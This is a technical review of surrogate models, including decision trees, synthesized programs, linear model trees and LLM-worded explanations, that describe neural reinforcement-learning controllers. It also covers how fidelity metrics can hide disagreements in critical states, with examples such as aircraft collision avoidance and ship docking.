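An engineer can remove the staircase by giving the tree an extra input that combines the existing ones in the right way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* does this for a network that balances a pole on a cart. The extra input, "pole urgency", is the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. It imitates a proportional-derivative controller, a standard controller that responds to the present error and how fast it is changing. A pole that leans right but is already swinging back has low urgency. On a chart of angle against angular velocity, one threshold on urgency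 is a diagonal line, which the tree would otherwise need many questions to approximate.

With this input, a tree with a maximum depth of 7 could balance the pole. The training data came from the network, with random noise added to its actions. The noise produced near-falls and recoveries in the data without a tree having to control the simulation.

However, the evidence for the extra input is weak. The work is a master's seminar project on a simple benchmark, and it includes no tree trained without pole urgency, so the input's contribution is unknown. It also reports that the pole swings about 0.5 radians either way, although an episode is supposed to fail at about 0.21, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

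In the invented example, the equivalent input is *gap*, the relative altitude at closest approach. With *gap* as an input, a tree needs only two questions and three leaves to match the program in every state. But a pilot can't be expected to work out 300 − 1,500 × 20/60 during an encounter, so the display would have to show the result. The engineer also has to know in advance which combination of inputs matters. If the network relied on something else that usually varies with *gap*, the tree would still look like textbook collision avoidance.

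### Questions about pairs of inputs

INTERPRETER, the method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies*, finds combinations of inputs without an engineer's help. Before fitting each tree, it adds the difference between every pair of inputs to the records, so that CART can split on, for example, whether the ball is higher than the paddle. It collects the records with DAgger or Q-DAgger, then turns the best tree into a Python program of nested if-statements and merges redundant branches. With up to 200 inputs, the pairs can exhaust a computer's memory, so the method first drops inputs that never change. In the game Seaquest, this leaves 54 of 172 inputs.

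Programs of 64 nodes matched or beat the networks' scores on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots but could not control two others.

A plain difference gives both inputs the same weight, which suits positions on a screen but not the invented controller. That controller's boundary lies at a third of the climb rate with 20 seconds left and at a sixth with 10. The boundary therefore depends on climb rate multiplied by time, but the only arithmetic in INTERPRETER's questions is subtraction.

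The extra questions can also mislead readers about what a policy depends on. One experiment used a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. INTERPRETER's program chose the same amounts every time, so its fidelity was 100%. Yet all its questions involve nitrogen. The first is whether nitrogen minus the days since sowing is below −17.5. An agricultural expert considered the program's use of inputs sound, but a reader would conclude that the original rule depends on nitrogen, when it depends only on the number of days since sowing. That reader could then predict the wrong amount for a field with unusual nitrogen levels.

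People can edit the programs directly. In Seaquest, the game gives no points for picking up a diver, and the agent rarely brought any to the surface. Adding one line that sends the agent up whenever it has a diver on board raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six questions used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two positions are 99.9% correlated in normal play, but not in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing one variable name prevented the drop in performance that this difference caused.

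These edits are useful only if the program replaces the network as the controller, because an edited program no longer describes the network. The Pong example is also weak evidence about the network, because the two variables have a correlation of 99.9% and CART could have picked either one, regardless of which the network used. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy above three alternatives for explainability, interpretability and trust, but the study included no operators.

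### Searching for a program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines a small programming language for policies and searches it for a good program. Besides constants and arithmetic, the language has a function called *peek*, which returns a sensor's reading from a chosen time step, and one called *fold*, which combines a run of recent readings, for example by adding them. These functions let a policy depend on past readings, which a tree that uses only the current readings cannot do.

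The space of possible programs is far too large to search without help, so an engineer first writes a *sketch*, a grammar of the programs allowed. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allows only PID controllers and if-statements that switch between them. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller adds up three terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change, each multiplied by a constant. The search finds the constants and the switching conditions as follows:

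1. Train a neural network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
2. Generate several programs that imitate these actions, test them on the track, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and adjust their constants to bring their outputs as close as possible to the network's.
4. Let the best of these programs drive a lap, and add the relabelled situations to the records, as DAgger does.
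5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

One resulting program controls acceleration. It uses two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track, and its two branches differ only in the target engine speed. Rewritten in plainer notation, it is:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40
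acceleration = 3.97 × (target − speed now)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 × (previous speed − speed now)
```

An engineer who knows PID control can see at once that the program holds the engine near a fixed speed and strongly resists sudden changes. For other readers, the large constant 48.79 is hard to interpret without knowing how much engine speed changes from one step to the next. The program is short, but predicting an acceleration from it requires five past readings and some arithmetic.

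The network and the program drove quite differently. The table gives their lap times on two tracks and the standard deviation of their steering commands, which is lower for smoother steering.

| Track | Lap, network | Lap, program | Steering spread, network | Steering spread, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 54.27 s | 61.56 s | 0.598 | 0.131 |
| Aalborg | 109.66 s | 158.87 s | 0.901 | 0.248 |

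When either the sketch or the extra records in step 4 were removed, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could finish a race. Without the network as a guide, it found one only for the easier track, and that program took more than two minutes per lap. The if-statements mattered less. Programs without them were 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easier track and about six seconds slower on Aalborg.

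The program was slower than the network but more robust. On four tracks not used in training, the network crashed every time and the program finished every time. When the two sensors that the program needs failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

Verma and colleagues present these differences as advantages, which they are when the program replaces the network, but they are faults when the program is meant to describe it. Someone who had studied the program would wrongly expect the network to steer gently and cope with a new track. The differences arise partly from the sketch, which restricts the search to combinations of PID controllers even if the network drives nothing like one. The search also uses closeness to the network only as a guide and stops according to reward, so it isn't designed to find an accurate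 description.

### Linear formulas in the leaves

A *linear model tree* keeps the yes-or-no questions but replaces the fixed answer in each leaf with a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The command can then vary smoothly within a leaf, but it may still jump at the boundary between leaves.

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues built linear model trees for a network that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour (*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, 2021). The network has two hidden layers of 400 units. Its nine inputs describe the ship's position relative to the berth, its heading and velocities, and the nearest obstacle. Its five outputs are the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them, so each leaf has five formulas.

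To grow the tree, the algorithm tries a grid of thresholds for each input, fits formulas by least squares on both sides of each threshold, and compares their squared errors in reproducing the network's commands. It keeps splitting until it reaches a maximum number of leaves. Limiting leaves instead of depth allows the tree to be more detailed near the berth, where manoeuvres are complex, than on open water. An improved version splits first on position and heading, then on the obstacle and finally on velocity, which roughly follows the logic of ship guidance systems.

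The table compares three trees by their average error and the standard deviation of the error. Both are percentages of each command's range, and each cell gives the lowest and highest values across the five commands.

| Leaves | Ordered splitting | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | 1.8–2.7% | 4.0–5.5% |
| 312 | yes | 1.3–2.2% | 3.5–4.6% |
| 467 | no | 3.8–7.8% | 6.8–11.2% |

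Ordering the questions made the trees both smaller and more accurate. In the 312-leaf tree, the standard deviation of every command's error was more than twice the average error, which suggests many small errors and some much larger ones. For the first thruster, the average error was 3.55 kilonewtons and the standard deviation was 7.78.

Errors in single commands can also overstate or understate the effect on the ship. A wrong angle has no effect while that thruster is idle, but small errors in several commands can add up to a very different total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total forces and turning moments produced by the tree and the network, which were similar apart from sudden jumps when the tree moved to another leaf. When the trees steered the ship, they failed in some difficult approaches that the network completed. The paper's text and figure captions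 differ on which trees failed in one of these approaches.

### Attributions on the bridge

Nobody can learn a tree with 312 leaves, and Gjærum and colleagues accept that even their 100-leaf tree is too big to follow as a whole. A seafarer would see *feature attributions* instead. The tree runs beside the network in real time, and for every command the software shows how much each input contributed. The attribution of an input is its weight times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute sizes of all such products:

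```
attribution(i) = weight(i) × value(i) / sum of |weight(j) × value(j)| over all inputs j
```

Suppose a version of the invented controller commands a climb rate instead of choosing among three actions. One leaf computes the command as 1,000 − 2 × relative altitude + 0.4 × climb rate − 10 × time. With the intruder 300 feet above, a climb rate of 1,500 and 20 seconds left, the three products are −600, 600 and −200, and the command is 800 feet per minute. Dividing each product by the sum of their absolute values, 1,400, gives attributions of −43%, +43% and −14%.

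The attributions leave out the constant of 1,000, although it is the largest term in the formula. As Gjærum and colleagues point out, the attributions also leave out the questions that led to the leaf, which matter too. Another weakness is that when the intruder is at exactly the same altitude as the aircraft, the relative altitude and its attribution are both zero, however dangerous the situation. In the docking problem, the distances are zero at the berth, so the display may show distance as unimportant just as the ship arrives.

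Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for developers and seafarers. Developers get plots of every attribution, input and command over a whole episode, with shading where the tree's command differs from the network's. They can study these at leisure in a simulator. Seafarers must decide quickly whether to intervene, while watching other instruments and with their own safety at risk. Their display shows the ship on a map with the thruster forces drawn on it, and reduces the attributions to four bars for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading.

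The software calculates each bar by adding the absolute attributions across the five commands. A long velocity bar therefore shows that velocity influenced the commands, but not whether the ship will speed up or slow down. The drawn forces show what the thrusters are doing now, and the seafarer has to guess what they will do next. No seafarer tested the display in this study. Gjærum and colleagues write that the intended users should evaluate both designs, including how quickly they take in the information and how it affects their trust.

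Attributions also replace readable rules in an example from air traffic flow management, where planners hold flights on the ground to keep airspace sectors within capacity. In *XDQN*, Kontogiannis and Vouros (2023) treat each flight as an agent with 81 inputs and eleven delay options, including no delay. They trained a network and a mimic model side by side and tested them on three busy days in Spanish airspace, each with more than 6,500 flights. The mimic is a boosted ensemble, a series of trees each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees can be up to 45 questions deep.

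The mimic and the network chose the same delay in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the day. These figures are averages over all of training, so they don't show how well the final mimic matched the final network. Trees with linear leaves failed completely at this task. The explanation of a decision lists the inputs that favoured the chosen delay over no delay, such as the sector where the flight's last bottleneck occurs. Kontogiannis and Vouros chose such summaries because air traffic operators had suggested that aggregated explanations would help. The researchers intend the mimic to replace the network after training, so its explanations would then at least be about the model that makes the decisions.

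### Trees of the next few steps

All these forms map the current situation to the current action, but an operator who has to approve a plan may care more about what comes afterwards. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a different kind of tree for people who approve a system's actions or carry out its recommendations, such as an analyst responding to a cyber attack. The root is the action recommended now, and each level below shows the actions that may follow. Each node gives the probability of reaching it, the expected return and examples of the situations that lead to it.

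The tree covers only futures that can follow from the current state, and the software builds a new one when needed:

1. Make many copies of the current state and apply the network's action to each in a simulator. Chance events make the copies turn out differently.
2. Look up the network's next action in every new state, and group the states by action, starting with the most common one.
3. If a state's action has no group of its own, put the state in the group whose action loses the least expected return.
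4. Add groups until the total loss falls below a threshold or the number of groups reaches a limit.
5. Repeat from the first step for each group, down to a maximum depth. Stop early in any group with too few copies.

The loss threshold controls fidelity, while the limits on groups, copies and depth control size. In their basic tests, Mern and colleagues used 1,000 copies, a minimum of 250 per group and a maximum depth of 10. Suppose that after one step the invented network gives *descend* in 800 copies, *no advice* in 150 and *climb* in 50, and that the limit is two groups. The 50 *climb* copies are merged into another group. The tree shows *no advice* as a possible next action but continues only from *descend*, because 150 is below the minimum. Rare developments therefore drop out first, and emergencies are often rare. Merging by lost return also hides disagreements that lose little return,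 as VIPER's weighting does.

A local tree could still show a pilot that the system may soon reverse its advice, which a tree that covers only present actions cannot. But a local tree takes time to read, so it suits slower decisions better. In a simulated epidemic, Mern and colleagues' tree showed the order in which a network would start vaccination programmes in several cities. A reader could see that the network favoured cities with many people still susceptible over those with the most infections.

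Mern and colleagues tested the trees by restricting the policy, at each step, to the actions on the current branch. This guarantees that the tree's forecast includes the action taken, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the network runs freely, as a true surrogate requires. With the restriction, the average score in the vaccination task fell by 1.6%, compared with 23% for a rival method that fits a simple linear model around the current state.

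On a grid-navigation task, loosening the loss threshold from 0.005 to 0.1 reduced the loss in score from 5.7% to 3.1%. But it also made the trees shallower, and the original policy took over as soon as a tree ended. The better score may therefore only mean that the trees covered fewer steps. Mern and colleagues didn't test whether people predict a policy better with such a tree.

### Goals and sentences

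A tree can also describe what a controller is trying to achieve, which none of the trees above do. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) does this with a *reward tree*. The tree scores the handling of a simulated fast jet at each moment and gives the rules behind the score. To build it, an evaluator compares pairs of flights and picks the better one in each. An algorithm then estimates a total score for each flight that fits these choices, divides the totals among the individual moments, and grows and prunes a tree that predicts a moment's score from 30 features, such as distance and roll.

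The tree then serves as the reward for training an agent to fly. A pilot who reads the tree learns what the agent was rewarded for, but would still have to work out which control movements achieve that. An imperfectly trained agent may not make those movements. The evaluators in the experiments were formulas, not pilots. For chasing another jet, the formula penalised any departure from a set distance and any flight below a safe altitude. Bewley and colleagues found that reward trees could compete with neural networks trained on the same comparisons, but it remains open whether a tree can capture the judgement of real pilots.

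A language model can try to infer an agent's goal from an ordinary surrogate tree. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the software converts the current state's path through the tree into text and gives it to the model with a description of the task, worked examples and the action to explain. The main test was a simulated search and rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. If the path checks only for unexplored rooms and not for visible rubble, the model can infer that the engineer is exploring.

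The path made a large difference when the engineer's or medic's current move fitted both exploring and rescuing. For agents that were exploring, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases with the path and in none without it, even when given samples of the agent's past behaviour. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that any agent in a rescue mission would put rescue first.

However, a path covers only the current decision. When a rescuing agent was about to complete its immediate goal, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in only 40% of cases. The path concerned the goal being completed and contained little about the next one.

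The tree may already differ from the controller, and a language model that puts the path into words may introduce further errors by adding details that the path doesn't contain. For example, if a tree matched its controller in 90% of states and a language model described its paths correctly 95% of the time, both would be right in only about 86% of cases, assuming independent errors. GPT-4 invented fewer details with the path than without it, but still invented some. The 29 participants in the user study could not reliably tell which explanations contained false information. A careful reader can check each question in a raw tree against the instruments, but a fluent sentence may leave out the threshold needed for that check.

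The two errors can also combine. With the intruder 800 feet above, the path through the invented tree ends in *climb*, but the network gives *descend*. A language model asked to use that path to explain the descent might write a convincing reason, and the pilot would have no sign that the tree disagreed with the network. Software could withhold the explanation whenever the two disagree, but the pilot would then get none in the states most likely to surprise them.

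## How fidelity is measured and what an average hides

An engineer who gives operators a surrogate can at least tell them how often it disagrees with the controller. Most papers report this as a single percentage, but its meaning depends on how the engineer compared the two and in which states.

### Four ways to compare two policies

For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, fidelity usually means action agreement, as defined earlier and in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). If d(s) is the share of the sample that falls in state s, the formula is:

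```
fidelity = sum over all states s of d(s) × match(s)
match(s) = 1 if surrogate(s) = controller(s), otherwise 0
```

Fidelity is harder to interpret when a network samples its actions from a probability distribution. In some state, it might give its three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A surrogate that names the most probable action counts as correct, but an operator who relies on it will still mispredict the network's action 30% of the time in that state.

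"Fidelity" also has a different meaning in this field. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests that remove the inputs or moments an explanation marks as important and measure how far the agent's performance drops. An operator can't tell from a high score on such a test how often a tree chooses the same action as the controller.

When the command is a number, such as a climb rate, exact matches are rare, so engineers measure the size of the error. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, a method for extracting rules from controllers with continuous commands, use the mean squared error (MSE). Another common measure, R², compares this error with the spread of the controller's commands:

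```
MSE = average over states of (controller(s) − surrogate(s))²
R²  = 1 − MSE / variance of the controller's commands
```

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the controller's average command. It therefore depends on how much the commands in the sample vary. A typical error of 100 feet per minute gives an R² of 0.99 if the commands have a standard deviation of 1,000 feet per minute, and 0 if they have a standard deviation of 100. Neither R² nor the typical error accounts for direction. An error of 100 feet per minute can mean a command of 2,300 instead of 2,400, or a gentle descent instead of a gentle climb.

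The third measure is the difference in return. Engineers run each policy in the simulator and subtract the surrogate's average return from the controller's. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead use the ratio of the two returns, which should be close to 1.

The fourth compares whole trajectories. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, discusses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the state-action pairs that occur under each policy. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is:

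```
JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)
KL(P, M) = sum over all pairs x of P(x) × log2(P(x) / M(x))
```

The result is 0 if both policies produce the same pairs equally often, and 1 if they have no pair in common. Simpler measures of behaviour over time can also be useful. For the pole-balancing tree described earlier, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* proposes counting how often the force changes direction.

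### Equal returns and opposite manoeuvres

Changing one symbol in the short program from the first section is enough to make these measures give different results. The program orders a descent if *gap* is greater than zero and a climb otherwise. Suppose the controller follows it exactly, while the surrogate also orders a descent when *gap* is zero. Two aircraft fly level at the same altitude, with 40 seconds to go and one decision per second.

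Neither policy gives advice for the first 10 seconds. With 30 seconds left, the controller orders a climb and the surrogate would order a descent. A second later the controller's aircraft is slightly above the intruder, and from then on both policies would order a climb. They agree in 39 of the 40 states that the controller visits, so fidelity is 97.5%.

If the surrogate flies the aircraft instead, the aircraft descends throughout. The two policies command opposite vertical directions for 30 seconds, yet both pass the intruder at the same distance and earn the same return. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.75, because they share only the first 10 of 40 state-action pairs. A pilot who used the surrogate to predict one second ahead would be wrong once, but one who used it beforehand to predict the whole manoeuvre would expect the aircraft to go the wrong way.

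One rare disagreement can also ruin the return, as the missed turn did in the earlier example of a line of states. Suppose only one of 100 encounters, each 40 seconds long, is dangerous. A tree copies the controller except in the last 10 seconds of that encounter, when it commands a climb toward the intruder. The tree agrees with the controller in 99.75% of all seconds but still causes a near-collision.

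*From Black Box to Executable Logic* gives an upper limit on the return lost at a given rate of disagreement. The limit is 2Rε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward in one step, ε is the disagreement rate, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and disagreement in 1% of states, the limit is 200R. Any two policies can differ by at most that much, so the limit is uninformative in this case.

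The same paper then multiplies the frequency of each disagreement by the return it loses. Only states in which the two policies disagree contribute to the difference in return. On a task with 16,944 reachable states, the median result was about 13,700 times tighter than the general limit.

Bewley gives an example from his earlier work on simulated driving. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the controller's actions in unseen records, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

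### Which states count

Every fidelity figure depends on the states in the sample. Bewley distinguishes the states the controller visits, those the surrogate visits when it is in control, and those the engineer considers interesting. The sample can also be a uniform grid, which divides the range of each input into equal steps and includes every combination.

Fidelity on the states the controller visits matters most, because those are the states an operator encounters. Fidelity on the states the surrogate visits matters if the surrogate is to take over control. But the controller's states include few emergencies, because a good controller prevents most of them. A surrogate that imitates it well also prevents them, while one that imitates it badly gets into emergencies that may not resemble the controller's.

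A uniform grid includes emergencies even if they rarely occur. In the invented example, states where the intruder is within 250 feet vertically and less than 10 seconds away make up 6.25% of the grid. But the grid also includes states that may never occur, and it grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten values per input, it has 1,000 states for the invented controller and a billion for the nine-input docking network.

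Lopez-Miguel and colleagues avoid random sampling of the whole state space for this reason. They record the states the controller visits and group similar ones into clusters, so that constantly visited regions count no more than occasionally visited ones. They then draw new states around the cluster centres. They use this sample for fitting, but a similar one could be used for testing if the controller has encountered at least a few emergencies.

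### How 95% can mean 60%

A hypothetical tree might match the network 95% of the time in normal operation but disagree with it 40% of the time in critical states, which make up 2% of that time.

| States (invented data) | Share of time | Disagreement within these states | Contribution to total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2% | 40% | 0.8 percentage points |
| All others | 98% | 4.3% | 4.2 percentage points |
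| Total | 100% | 5% | 5.0 percentage points |

Fidelity in critical states is only 60%, but these states account for just 0.8 of the 5 percentage points of overall disagreement. Correcting every disagreement in them would raise overall fidelity to 95.8%, while correcting all the others would raise it to 99.2% and leave the pilot no better informed in an emergency. An engineer who optimises the average therefore gains far more by correcting disagreements in harmless states. VIPER's weighting counteracts this by giving priority to critical states.

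If a controller spends 2% of its time in critical states, an overall fidelity of 95% is compatible with any fidelity from 0% to 100% in those states, because the 5% disagreement could include all of them or none. In general, if F is overall fidelity and c is the share of time spent in critical states, the lowest possible fidelity in them is 1 − (1 − F)/c, or zero if that is negative. When c is 2%, an engineer would need an overall fidelity of 99.9% to guarantee 95% in critical states from the average alone.

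The average also depends on the sample. If critical states made up 6.25% of the sample, as they do on the grid, and the disagreement rates within the two groups didn't change, the same tree would have a fidelity of 93.5%.

A high average may also just reflect how often the controller repeats the same output. If it gives no advice 95% of the time, a tree that always answers *no advice* has 95% fidelity. In *ReShap* (2026), the records of two Atari controllers contained only one distinct action, so a constant answer would match them every time.

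Real collision-avoidance systems have a similar imbalance. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) studied a version of ACAS X for drones, which takes its advisories from large tables. They compared the tables with five neural networks trained to imitate them in less memory. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where they order a turn. If turns made up 2% of a sample, the network with the lowest agreement on turns would still have an overall fidelity of about 97%.

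Here the network imitates the table, and the states come from the table's grid, not from flights. Other networks have matched their tables more closely. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns after adjusting the training to preserve the best advisory. Their table had 120 million states, compared with about 450 million in the five tables of Boniol and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

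They also fitted decision trees to their table. Trees of up to 100 megabytes, far too large for anyone to read, still gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states.

A single wrong advisory can be serious because it may call for a manoeuvre towards the intruder, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a simulated encounter in which the aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path. The two aircraft were more than 50,000 feet apart when the network issued a turn advisory that eventually led to a near-collision.

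Reporting fidelity in critical states separately would remedy this, but it takes a large sample of normal operation. A test on 1,000 states from normal operation would contain about 20 critical ones. If the tree matched the network in 12 of them, the true match rate in critical states could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 370 independent critical states, or more than 18,000 states from normal operation. Deliberately sampling emergencies would take far fewer states in total.

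The engineer also has to decide which states are critical. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) selects those in which the policy greatly prefers a few actions to all others. One test selects a state if the entropy of its action probabilities is below a threshold. The entropy is 0.16 bits for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.57 bits for 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The paper found a test based on action values more reliable, since training can raise a policy's entropy for unrelated reasons. Both tests use the controller's own outputs, so they may miss an emergency in which those outputs wrongly rate the actions as similar.

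### Where disagreements lie

Disagreements between the tree and the controller are likely near the boundaries between actions, in rarely visited states, and outside the range of the training records. Most of the measurements come from related problems, so applying them to readable trees that describe neural controllers involves some inference.

In the invented example, the staircase produces errors only along the slanted boundary. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves a more general result for rules that test one input at a time. If the rules divide each input into B steps, disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but the number of rules for a slanted boundary with d inputs grows at least in proportion to B to the power of d − 1. Ignoring constant factors, ten steps require at least 100 rules for three inputs and 100,000 for six.

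*Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) trained several models to predict how a device forms droplets. The models disagreed most near transitions between physical regimes. The paper attributes this to each model placing the boundary slightly differently. Boniol and colleagues similarly attribute the networks' low agreement on turns to narrow regions with complicated boundaries, but they report separate figures for turns and "clear of conflict", not for states near a boundary and states far from one.

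*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that classifiers trained for the same task consistently disagreed more where data were sparse. A surrogate tree probably also disagrees more with its network in rarely visited states, because a few records have little influence on the tree's splits. The comparison is indirect, though, since the classifiers were all fitted to data and none was imitating another.

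Outside the sampled range, a tree extends its outermost leaves. The invented tree gives the same output for an intruder 3,000 feet above as for one 300 feet above, whatever the network does. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* reports a similar failure in trees extracted from a network on an 8-by-8 grid. The trees worked on that grid but had zero return on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids. A nine-rule logic program extracted from the same training layout had returns close to the network's on both of the other grids. The experiment measured return, but the trees can't have matched the network's actions if the network succeeded where they had zero return.

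### Larger trees, softer trees and pruned trees

A larger tree can fit more boundaries, but this doesn't always improve agreement or return. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary "hard" trees with *soft* trees at depths of 2 to 9. At each question, a soft tree calculates a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. A soft tree can follow a slanted boundary but is harder to read.

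The trees were trained on records from networks for cart-pole and mountain car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Agreement between the trees and the networks was measured on uniform grids.

| Measure | Hard trees | Soft trees |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, agreement | almost the same at every depth | highest at depth 9 |
| Cart-pole, return | full score at every depth except 3 | full score, within the margin of error, at depths 2 to 5 and 7 |
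| Mountain car, agreement | rises with depth | highest at depth 5 |
| Mountain car, return | equal to or slightly above the network from depth 7 | below the network; closest at depth 5 |

On cart-pole, a hard tree with three questions earned the full score, and more depth added almost no agreement with the network. The paper's list of soft trees with a full score omits the one with the best agreement, at depth 9. But the paper also states that, except at depth 6, every soft tree that agreed with the network more than the hard trees did had a full score. These statements contradict each other, so the soft-tree result is uncertain.

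Dahlin and colleagues acknowledge that the cart-pole grid probably covers more states than the network visits. Every episode starts with the pole almost upright, and a good controller keeps it there. Agreement on the grid is therefore measured over many states that have little effect on the return or on an operator.

They also compared the returns that the network and each tree earned from the same starting states. On mountain car, the result hardly changed with tree depth, even though the hard trees' agreement rose. It also predicted average performance less well than agreement did.

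Pruning makes a tree smaller after training. Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested it on surrogates with a separate linear model tree for each action. The formulas in each tree's leaves estimate that action's Q-value, and the surrogate takes the action with the highest estimate. They passed 30,000 new records through the trees and removed leaves wherever a formula higher in the tree had a smaller squared error than all the leaves below it combined.

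The table shows the cart-pole results. The error is the median difference between the surrogate's Q-values and the network's. Both networks scored 500, compared with 21.4 for random actions, but one was less affected by noise in its inputs.

| Network imitated | Pruned afterwards | Leaves | Q-value error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less robust | no | 121.2 | 3.30 | 19.4 |
| Less robust | yes | 63.8 | 1.20 | 17.3 |
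| More robust | no | 116.8 | 1.60 | 53.9 |
| More robust | yes | 84.6 | 1.42 | 62.2 |

For the less robust network, pruning removed almost half the surrogate's leaves and nearly two-thirds of its error, but the surrogate still played no better than chance. The pruned surrogate of the more robust network had a larger error but played better, though it still scored far below 500. Green and Sheppard suggest that the less robust network's surrogate strayed into states for which the network had no reliable policy.

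On mountain car, surrogates of one network had errors of 462 to 497 and came close to its score, while surrogates of the other had errors of 131 to 158 and got the worst possible score. Comparing these errors across networks reveals little, because errors this large mean that some of the Q-value estimates were far from any possible return. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a true Q-value in this task can't be below −100.

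Q-value error is also a poor substitute for action agreement, because the choice of action depends only on which Q-value is highest. If a network gives two actions −1.0 and −1.2, errors of 0.15 in opposite directions can reverse the choice. Julian and colleagues found this problem in the aircraft table, where the two best advisories often have similar scores. A network trained only to minimise squared error reproduced the table's turn advisories in just 72% to 74% of states. Their adjusted training, mentioned above, prevents most of these mismatches by penalising errors more heavily if they lower the best advisory's score or raise another's.

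### Different trees for one controller

Extracting a tree twice from the same controller can produce two different trees. *Approximation Trees* (2018) explains that a small change in the records can change an early question, which affects every question below it. In the invented example, suppose the records also include the distance to the intruder, which usually falls as the time remaining falls. A question about either input would separate the records almost equally well, so a few extra records could decide which one CART puts first. Depending on the tree, a pilot would then learn that the controller reacts to time or that it reacts to distance.

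The two trees might have the same fidelity in normal operation but disagree when an intruder approaches unusually slowly. At most one can be right in that case, and the average fidelity doesn't show which. *Approximation Trees* warns that a reader's understanding may depend more on the particular records than on the network. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) likewise argues that a tree is interpretable only if its structure is stable.

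Part of this problem is easy to fix with a simulator, because the controller can label as many states as the engineer wants. *Approximation Trees* generates new records at each question as needed to stabilise the choice. But more records help little when two inputs almost always move together, like the two vertical positions in Pong. An engineer can vary them independently if the simulator allows it and the resulting states are realistic. Extracting several trees and comparing them would at least show which questions recur.

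Similar outputs don't prove similar reasoning. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods of describing random forests in 11 simulated settings and on 67 data sets. The methods that best reproduced a forest's predictions did not necessarily best reproduce its use of variables. An operator who only predicts the controller's next action may not mind if a tree uses different variables, as long as it predicts the action correctly. The difference matters more to an investigator, or to an operator who has to judge what the controller will do when a sensor fails.

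### High fidelity without the network's advantage

Even a surrogate with high fidelity may leave out whatever makes the network perform well. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows this with a network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions reproduced them with an R² of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs, without the network, did better than the surrogate, with an R² of 0.78.

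The size of that drop is puzzling. If all these figures came from one data set, least squares would imply that most of the network's remaining error was linear, and that a simple linear correction could raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. The split between training and test data may therefore explain part of the result.

Eshbaugh's main argument doesn't depend on the drop, because no linear surrogate can predict costs better than the best linear formula. Any advantage the network has over that formula must come from the part the surrogate fails to copy.

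In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on middle-income areas and then tested the surrogate outside that range. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle-income areas and fell to 0.29 in the poorest. It was also about 0.65 in the richest areas, even though the surrogate predicted prices better than the network there and clearly worse in the middle range.

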